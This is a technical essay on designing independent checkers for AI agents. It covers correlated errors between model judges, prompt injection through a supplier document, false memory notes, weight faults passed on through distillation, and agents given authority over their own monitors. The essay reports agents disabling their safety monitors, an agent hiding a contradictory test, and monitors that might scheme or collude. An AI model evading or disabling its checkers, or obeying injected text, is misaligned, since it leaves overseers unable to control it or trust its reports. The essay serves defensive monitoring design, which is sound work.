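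The same model did much better when asked which ingredients it would use for a particular dish. Its answers matched its later recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based only on how often it avoided each ingredient. For a small model, asking what it would do in a specific case seems more useful than asking which rules it has, though a larger model might list its rules more completely.

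### Departures that the model doesn't recognise

The work on confession and the work on self-attribution bias concern different stages of the same process. A model reports a departure only if it recognises the departure and then discloses it. If r is the share of departures it recognises and c is the share of those that it discloses, then

recall = r × c.

In Ozer and Nti's experiment, r was about 95%. If every clear disclosure came from an episode in which the model had recognised the conflict, c was about 28%. The other rows are invented:

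| Departures recognised (r) | Of those, disclosed (c) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 27% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 40% | 28% | 11% |
| 40% | 95% | 38% |

Honesty training raises c, which is very valuable when a coding agent has noticed a contradictory test and kept quiet about it. It helps much less when r is low, because a model can't report what it hasn't noticed. Self-attribution bias lowers r, especially for bad actions. Checking in a fresh context can recover some of that loss, but not the part caused by misunderstanding the instruction.

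Vague requests probably have the lowest r. The agent that tidied a folder and deleted the only copy of the production passwords may have mistaken the file for an unneeded old backup. In that case, it would honestly answer yes if asked whether it had followed the user's instructions. Confession training would not change that answer, and a grader that made the same mistake would reward it.

The operator can learn more from such an agent by asking which files it deleted and what it checked before deleting each one than by asking whether it followed its instructions. The agent can report these facts without identifying its mistake. Software can then compare the list of deleted files with the file system's record, and if the agent reports no check for a second copy, a person reading the answer can see the mistake.

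## How independent is one model from another?

An agent can't report a mistake it doesn't recognise, but a second model might catch it. Whether it does depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. If both models mistake an old-looking backup for rubbish, the second will approve its deletion for the same reason the first proposed it.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Two checkers miss independently if knowing that one has missed a departure doesn't change the chance that the other has missed it too. If each misses 10% of departures and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The correlation between their misses, written ρ, is 0 in that case and 1 if they always miss the same departures. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. For checkers with miss rates p and q, the general formula is

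P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

If two checkers each catch 90% of departures from instructions and their misses are independent, the second catches 90% of the departures that the first misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 45% of those departures. Testing each checker separately can't reveal this difference, because each has 90% recall on all departures in both cases.

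Two checkers can miss the same departures from instructions even if they share no parts or information. Suppose one departure in ten is hard to spot, and each checker, deciding separately, misses 74% of the hard ones and 3% of the rest. Each checker then misses about 10% of all departures, and both miss the same departure about 5.5% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their misses.

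### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers argued about this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and software takes a majority vote on the outputs. Estimates of its reliability often assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

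Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 tests, each program ran on a million random inputs. The researchers recorded a failure if the program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

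The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

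More than one programmer made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. A shared mistake doesn't always cause many joint failures, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited precision, but this made programs fail together only eight times.

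#### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered the criticisms in detail in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The critics said that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs ran. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. The 200 inputs were only an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their programs before that. Knight and Leveson also cited a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

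The critics also said that their own experiments had produced few identical faults. But they had counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson had found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could still make both fail on the same input. A NASA-led team tested 20 programs for independence in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and, according to Knight and Leveson, reached the same conclusion they had.

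Another objection was that programs can fail together but give different wrong answers, so a vote would at least reveal the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no majority still fails to provide its service. The objection has some merit where an alarm is enough, but it doesn't apply to two checkers that can only flag or pass an action, because if both miss a departure from the instructions, they both pass the action and there is no disagreement to reveal.

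Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and they did not say that diversity was useless. Their figures suggest that it reduced failures by a factor of about 18. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million, and a vote among three failed about 40 times in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million.

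### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The students worked alone and were forbidden to discuss the project. Developers of language models often train them on overlapping data with similar methods, so there is more reason to expect shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer:

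| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer, if choosing at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. An operator also needs to know how often both models are wrong, which this measure leaves out.

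Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that covers right and wrong answers and adjusts for accuracy. Without that adjustment, two good models would look alike just because both are usually right. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that are as accurate as the pair being compared. Suppose each question has five options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.8. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2²/4, or 0.65. If observed agreement is 0.72, κ is (0.72 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.2. For two equally accurate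 checkers that only flag or pass, κ equals the correlation ρ used above.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, κ was higher in the more accurate groups. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Much newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In a larger group of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as among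 Google's Gemini models (0.40). Using a checker from another company therefore gave no clear gain in independence.

The trend is probably real, but wrong reference answers in the benchmark may account for part of the 0.56. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Each of the three judges made only about 32 errors, so a few of these shared false errors could raise the correlation noticeably. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently on 6% of pairs, their measured correlation would be about 0.2. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors made little difference, but they reported this for a panel of weaker judges, which made so many real errors that a few false ones would matter little.

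#### Panels of judges

A common response to unreliable judges is to use more of them. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ̄, their votes contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94%. Extra judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ̄, which is about 2.6 here.

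The reference answers in that test were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority views. A test on overeager actions would have the same problem. Neither the panel studies nor the earlier comparisons measured how often models miss an agent's departures from its instructions, so an operator shouldn't assume that the same correlations apply to those misses.

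### Leniency towards a model's own family

A judge can be lenient without favoring any model, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company or family. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right less often than the Llama model, 41% of the time compared with 51%.

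Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour models from their own family beyond what quality explains. They compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received an average of 62.0% support from a Qwen judge and 54.4% from judges in three other families. All four families showed such an advantage, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The advantage persisted when the researchers controlled for human ratings of the answers. It shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable each judge found the text, which fits the earlier finding that models favour familiar wording.

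These were open-weight models from 2024, and other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores as the reference and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own families. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were. Family bias is therefore worth testing for, but an operator can't assume it exists or always favours the agent.

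### What a checker can have of its own

A checker can be independent of the model it checks in its weights and training data, its context, its objective, and its authority over the system. Operators can choose these largely separately, so calling a checker "independent" is vague unless the operator specifies in which respects.

| Checker | Weights and training data | Context | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
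| Follow-up question to the agent | Same | Same | Changed only by the question |
| Copy of the agent in a fresh context | Same | Separate | Changed only by the prompt |
| Another developer's model | Separate weights, probably overlapping data | Separate | Set by its own training and prompt |
| Fixed rule in separate software | None | Separate event record | Set by the rule |

Running a copy of the agent in a fresh context avoids self-attribution bias, and text injected into the agent's session can't reach the copy unless software passes it on. But the copy has the same weights, so if the agent wrongly treats a command as affecting only temporary files, the copy will probably make the same mistake.

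The reviewer's objective matters because pressure to finish a task can lead a model to treat restrictions as obstacles. OpenAI gave Codex a separate reviewer for this reason. Developers can prompt a copy of the agent to only judge an action, but the prompt can't undo a habit that training rewarded in both the agent and its copy.

The checker's authority depends on how the operator sets up the system. A checker with different weights, context and objective gives little protection if the agent can rewrite the checker's instructions or switch it off. Even a checker that the agent can't disable may fail at the same time as the agent if the two share infrastructure.

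### The strongest checker or a different one

When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring its internal coding agents, one commenter objected that the company was using its latest AI to monitor itself. The commenter asked why the model would report itself if it started to scheme. Marcus Williams, who worked on the monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that this was a concern and that the company had to watch for collusion and measure it. He still thought it made sense, on balance, to rely mainly on the most powerful models. The main problem OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. He added that in practice OpenAI checked every session several times with different monitors, including older models.

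Other commenters liked the idea of combining quality with difference. One warned that a small model might not be different enough, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and the small models may pick up the same faults.

There is good evidence for using a strong model if the operator can have only one checker. Stronger reviewers did better in OpenAI's tests of Auto-review. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests models as monitors for misbehaviour, found that commercial models struck the best balance between misses and false alarms more often than open ones. Kohli found that the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. Even if a weaker model makes different mistakes, it is of little use as a checker if it makes far more of them.

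The case for using a different model is stronger when it works alongside the first one. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much weaker open-weight ones. Unequal accuracy limits this correlation, but at these error rates it could still have reached nearly 0.5, so the low figure reflects different mistakes.

The formula for joint misses shows what this could mean for a checker. Suppose that a strong model errs on 8% of cases and a weak one on 34%, roughly as in that study, and that these rates apply equally to departures and compliant cases. An action raises an alarm if either checker flags it:

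| Checkers | Departures missed | Compliant cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One strong model | 8% | 8% |
| One weak model | 34% | 34% |
| Two strong models, correlation 0.56 | 4.8% | 11% |
| Strong and weak models, correlation 0.07 | 3.6% | 38% |
| Two strong models, independent | 0.6% | 15% |

Adding the weak model catches slightly more departures than adding a second strong one, but it more than triples the false alarms. A stricter cut-off for the weak model would reduce the false alarms but also miss some of the extra departures. Adding a less similar model therefore helps, but the model still has to be accurate enough for its alarms to be worth reading.

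Hossain and colleagues' voting experiment also gave mixed results. On the 400 pairs, a majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six leading and five weaker models. On a second collection, about safety, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. The best model to pair with a judge may also depend on the kind of mistake. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges on prompts containing misleading cues, such as a false claim that most people prefer one answer. Adding a second model from the same family corrected only part of the damage, and the best choice from another family varied with the cue.

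Williams's practice of adding older models is therefore reasonable, though an older model from the same company is probably less independent than the open-weight models in that study. His argument for strong monitors is most convincing for the eagerness that OpenAI observed, since noticing it requires a good understanding of the task. It doesn't address the commenter's worry about scheming. The studies of correlated errors measure honest mistakes, and a model could deliberately stay silent however capable it is. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, both may have the same reason to stay silent, so a checker with different weights is worth having for that risk even if it is weaker.

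An operator can measure the overlap in ordinary mistakes by running both checkers on the same labelled departures and counting how many both miss. If each checker misses 10% of 200 departures, they should share about two misses if they are independent and about 11 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. That difference is usually large enough to detect. The method stops working when misses are very rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. An operator who multiplies two miss rates of 0.1% to get one in a million would need millions of labelled departures to check the answer.

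## What happens when the checker and the checked model are compromised together?

Two checkers that share nothing can still miss the same hard cases. A single event can also disable both, so that they miss cases either would normally catch. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The Clementine spacecraft's thruster timeout failed this way because it ran on the processor that had locked up.

A fault that affects both the model and its checker limits how much a better checker can help. Suppose a working checker misses 10% of departures from instructions, and 30% of departures come from a fault that also disables the checker. The checker then misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, of all departures. Cutting its miss rate when working from 10% to 1% only lowers the total to 30.7%. Tests on labelled departures won't reveal the problem unless the fault is present during the test.

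What the checker loses depends on what it shares with the agent:

| What they share | Example of a fault | What the checker still receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | An injected instruction in a document | The request, the document and the action | A reading of them that the injected text can't influence |
| Stored memory or summaries | A false note that the user approved something | The current session and the note | The original messages, which would contradict the note |
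| Weights | A fault from training | Everything the operator sends it | Sound judgment wherever the fault applies |
| Authority over settings, logs and alerts | An agent that can change who gets alerts | Possibly everything | A reliable record, or anyone to receive its warning |

The faults also differ in how long they last. Injected text disappears when the software discards the context, but a false note stays in later sessions until someone deletes it. A fault in the weights affects every session of every copy until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

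### An email assistant and a hostile document

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's proposal. One sentence in the document tells the assistant to forward the company's price list to an outside address for checking. The assistant treats this as an instruction and proposes to send the file. Before the email goes out, one of four checkers judges the proposal:

| Checker | Reads the injected text | Can it still object? |
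|---|---|---|
| The assistant, asked in the same context | Yes | Sometimes |
| A fresh copy with the whole transcript | Yes | More often, but the text may mislead it too |
| A model with only the user's request and the proposed action | No | Yes, because the user asked only for a summary |
| A fixed rule on recipients | No | Yes, if the address isn't on the approved list |

The self-check runs in the same context that produced the mistake, where forwarding the file appears as the assistant's own action. It could still flag the mistake, since a direct question may lead the model to compare the action with the request. A fresh copy avoids self-attribution bias, but it reads the same document with the same weights, so a sentence that misled the first copy may well mislead the second.

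The third checker can have the same weights as the assistant and still catch the problem. It compares "summarise this proposal" with "send the price list to this address", and the request doesn't call for sending anything. Auto mode's classifier relies on a similarly restricted view. The comparison works less well if the user wrote "deal with this proposal", because sending prices might then be part of the job, and the evidence is in the document, which the checker doesn't read. Injected text can also reach the checker if the assistant has copied it into the proposed email. Software can reduce that risk by giving the checker only the recipient and the file name.

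The fixed rule only checks whether the recipient's address is on the approved list, so no wording in the document can alter the check. However, the rule doesn't distinguish between sending a price list and sending a thank-you note. If the hostile sentence names the supplier's own address, and the supplier is on the approved list, the rule lets the file through. It also blocks a legitimate first email to a new customer. And if the assistant can add contacts to the list, it can bypass the rule by adding the recipient first.

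The last two checkers complement each other well. If either can block the email, the file gets out only when both fail, for instance when the request is vague and the recipient is approved. Adding the fresh copy would help with vague requests, as long as its approval can't override a block from the others.

### A detector inside the machine or outside it

The checkers that read the most in this example are also the easiest to mislead. In computer security, intrusion detectors, which look for signs that an attacker has taken over a machine, have a similar problem. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) compares the two usual places to put one. A detector on the machine itself can examine its files, memory and running programs closely, but an attacker who controls the operating system can blind the detector or make it report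 misleading data. A detector on the network is harder to attack, but it sees only the machine's traffic, so the attacker can more easily disguise what is happening.

They proposed a third place for the detector, outside the machine it monitors, where it would work through a virtual machine monitor. This is a thin layer of software that runs beneath an operating system and gives it what looks like its own computer. Through this layer, the detector can read the machine's memory directly, while programs on the machine can't reach the detector. One module of their prototype, Livewire, looked for running programs that the machine was concealing. It was especially effective against rootkits, the tools intruders use to hide, because every rootkit they tested hid programs.

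Separation also changes what happens when the detector crashes. A detector on the machine it monitors usually fails open, so activity continues unmonitored. Livewire could instead suspend the virtual machine until the detector restarted.

An intruder can still mislead the detector by rearranging the operating system's records, because the detector relies on their layout to interpret raw memory. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore treat everything from the machine as potentially false or harmful. They also assume that the layer itself is hard to break into, mainly because it is simple. They cite two such layers of about 30,000 lines of code each. These are far closer than any language model to Anderson's ideal of a mechanism small enough to verify.

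The trade-off carries over to language models quite well. A self-check resembles the detector on the machine, and a check of the tool log resembles the one on the network. An activation probe is closest to introspection. But engineers designed an operating system's records and know what they mean, whereas a probe has to be trained on examples to interpret a pattern of activations.

The analogy is weaker when the outside checker is itself a language model. Livewire could use ordinary programs to reject malformed data, but a language model has no equally reliable way to separate text it should examine from text it should obey. Running the checker on another machine protects its settings and files from the agent, but the hostile sentence can still influence the checker's judgment if it appears in the transcript.

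### Stored memory and summaries

Some agents keep notes between sessions. Suppose the email assistant, after reading the proposal, writes in its notes that the user allows price lists to go to this supplier. A later session loads the note but not the proposal, so a scan for injected instructions finds nothing. If the checker accepts the note as a record of the user's wishes, it will approve the email, even with the restricted view.

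Compaction can cause a similar failure when the summary drops a limit that the user set, as in auto mode. In both cases the checker needs the user's original messages, stored where the agent can't edit them. Software should also label each note as written by the user or the agent, so that the checker can use the agent's notes as information without accepting them as permission.

A monitor also has to recognise when two parts of a long job belong to the same job. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes a separate system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI says monitoring and automatic stopping depend on how the developer's software preserves the conversation. With some methods, including OpenAI's own compaction, the system can recognise a continued conversation and block further steps.

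### A compiler that vouches for itself

A fault in the weights is harder to deal with, because a clean context and accurate records don't remove it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) gave the classic example of a tool that hides its own corruption, a compiler. Compilers translate the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. Programmers had written the C compiler in C, so they used each version to build the next.

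Thompson first changed the compiler to recognise the password-checking program and make it accept a second, secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. He then added code that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both changes whenever somebody compiled it. After building this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The corrupted binary would still insert them into every compiler it built from the clean source.

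A reviewer who reads the compiler's source code finds nothing, and rebuilding the compiler from that code restores the fault. Thompson concluded that no scrutiny of source code can protect people who use untrusted code. He added that such faults become harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor.

Something similar could happen when developers use one model to write another's training data, filter that data and then judge the result. A fault could persist through all three steps even if people find nothing wrong with the data. But Thompson's change was deliberate and reproduced itself exactly, whereas training passes on traits unevenly, if at all.

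A later doctoral dissertation offers a countermeasure to Thompson's trick. A developer compiles the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. Any difference is grounds for suspicion. This comparison doesn't work for language models, because training a model again from a different starting point produces different weights even when nothing is wrong.

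### Faults passed between related models

A copy of the agent has all of the agent's faults, but whether a related model has them depends on how the developer trained it. Developers often use distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In research on subliminal learning, a teacher with some trait, such as a favourite animal, produces data that seems unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student trained on the numbers may then name the same favourite animal.

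Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give bad answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it as the teacher. The students started from the original, well-behaved model. Some learned from the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, after a filter had removed anything harmful, and others from its answers to mathematics problems. The researchers then measured how often each model gave coherent but harmful answers:

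| Model | Ordinary requests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student trained on its own text, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student trained to match the teacher's word probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time and the teacher 83.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash both filtered the data and judged the answers, so a flaw in it could have affected both steps, though the researchers checked its judgments against human labels and a second model. Subtle traces of bad advice may also have passed the filter. That explanation is less convincing for the mathematics data, where students gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time even when the text consisted of correct reference answers and the teacher supplied only the probabilities. Training with a well-behaved teacher brought misaligned students back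 close to the original model's rate.

The students in that experiment were as closely related to the teacher as possible. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the relationship, using small models, number lists and animal preferences. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
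|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out every run that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain, but the drop from the first row to the others is still large. With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that favored cats named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training.

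Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. The paper also reports that the effect depended heavily on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

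Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the training method matters. In their tests, a student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one trained in full. Full training could also pass on the preference, given far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full training in a small model. Calling this transfer an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, but a distilled model may not inherit its teacher's faults.

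Because a checker's fault can depend on the prompt, a developer could test the checker under one system prompt, find no fault, and deploy it under another that brings the fault out. Testing only for the teacher's exact fault may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up related traits. The method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) might help, because it identifies inherited traits from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

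These experiments measure students' own behaviour and don't test how well students judge their teachers. A student that has inherited a tendency to give bad medical advice might still recognise bad advice when asked to review it. Still, the results are a reason to prefer a checker from another model family when the concern is a fault in training.

### Authority over the checker

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened monitoring meant to cover them or the software they launched, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The checked process should therefore not control its checker, logs or alerts.

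In practice, this means the agent works with credentials (passwords and keys) that don't allow it to change the checker's rules or choose which sessions the checker covers. The software that carries out tool calls should write the log, and the agent should not be able to alter or delete entries. Alerts should go directly from the checker to people, and only somebody outside the session should be able to change the list of recipients. An alarm that goes off when the checker falls silent can reveal that it has stopped, but can miss a checker that is running normally while its warnings reach nobody. An occasional test alert that a person has to acknowledge tests the whole route from the checker to that person.

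The platform should also automatically attach a monitor to any agent or long-running job that an agent launches, and refuse to run it without one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a gap in how it enforced monitoring on such jobs. OpenAI has instructed Auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for each category of work, which is a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to automatically end any work that falls short. Automatic termination seems more dependable, because a short program can confirm that a monitor is attached, while Auto-review has to interpret what a proposed change would do.

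Work on the monitor is a difficult case because the agent needs to edit the code that checks it. The agent can propose the change in a separate copy while the installed version keeps running. A person then decides whether to install the new version, and should also review changes to its tests, since a weaker test could let a weaker monitor pass.

### The cost of separation

The most visible drawback of runtime checks is the computing power they need. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* notes that OpenAI described its broad misalignment monitoring as requiring substantial compute. A second opinion from another developer's model costs extra and sends the data to another company.

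An agent that must stop whenever its checker is unavailable loses about nine hours a year if the checker is down 0.1% of the time. If a thousand agents share the checker, an outage stops all of them at once. Garfinkel and Rosenblum noted that network detectors often can't fail closed because many machines share the connection. An operator could let agents keep reading during an outage and hold only the actions that change something.

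Separation can also take too much of people's time. In the Help Net Security article *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of Coralogix, whose team builds guardrails for agents, argues that requiring human approval for every action on a live system makes agents nearly useless during an incident. He proposes letting approved read-only queries run automatically, checking reversible changes more closely, and keeping human approval for actions that are irreversible or could have widespread effects.

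Some of the most valuable ways to separate an agent from its checker require few resources. Denying the agent permission to edit its alert settings uses almost no computing power, although somebody has to set up the permissions and handle legitimate changes. Livewire's checks that waited for a forbidden event had no measurable effect on speed. An operator with a limited budget should therefore start by removing the agent's authority over its checker. The next step should be to give the checker a restricted view of the session, which takes an extra model call on a short input. A checker with different weights usually costs more and is less useful while the agent can still switch it off.

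The separate system also needs protection. Garfinkel and Rosenblum recommended giving the detector few powers beyond control of the machine it watched, so that an attacker who broke into the detector could not easily take over the layer beneath. A monitor for language models regularly reads hostile text. It should be able to pause other agents' work, but it doesn't need permission to send email, change files or edit its own rules.
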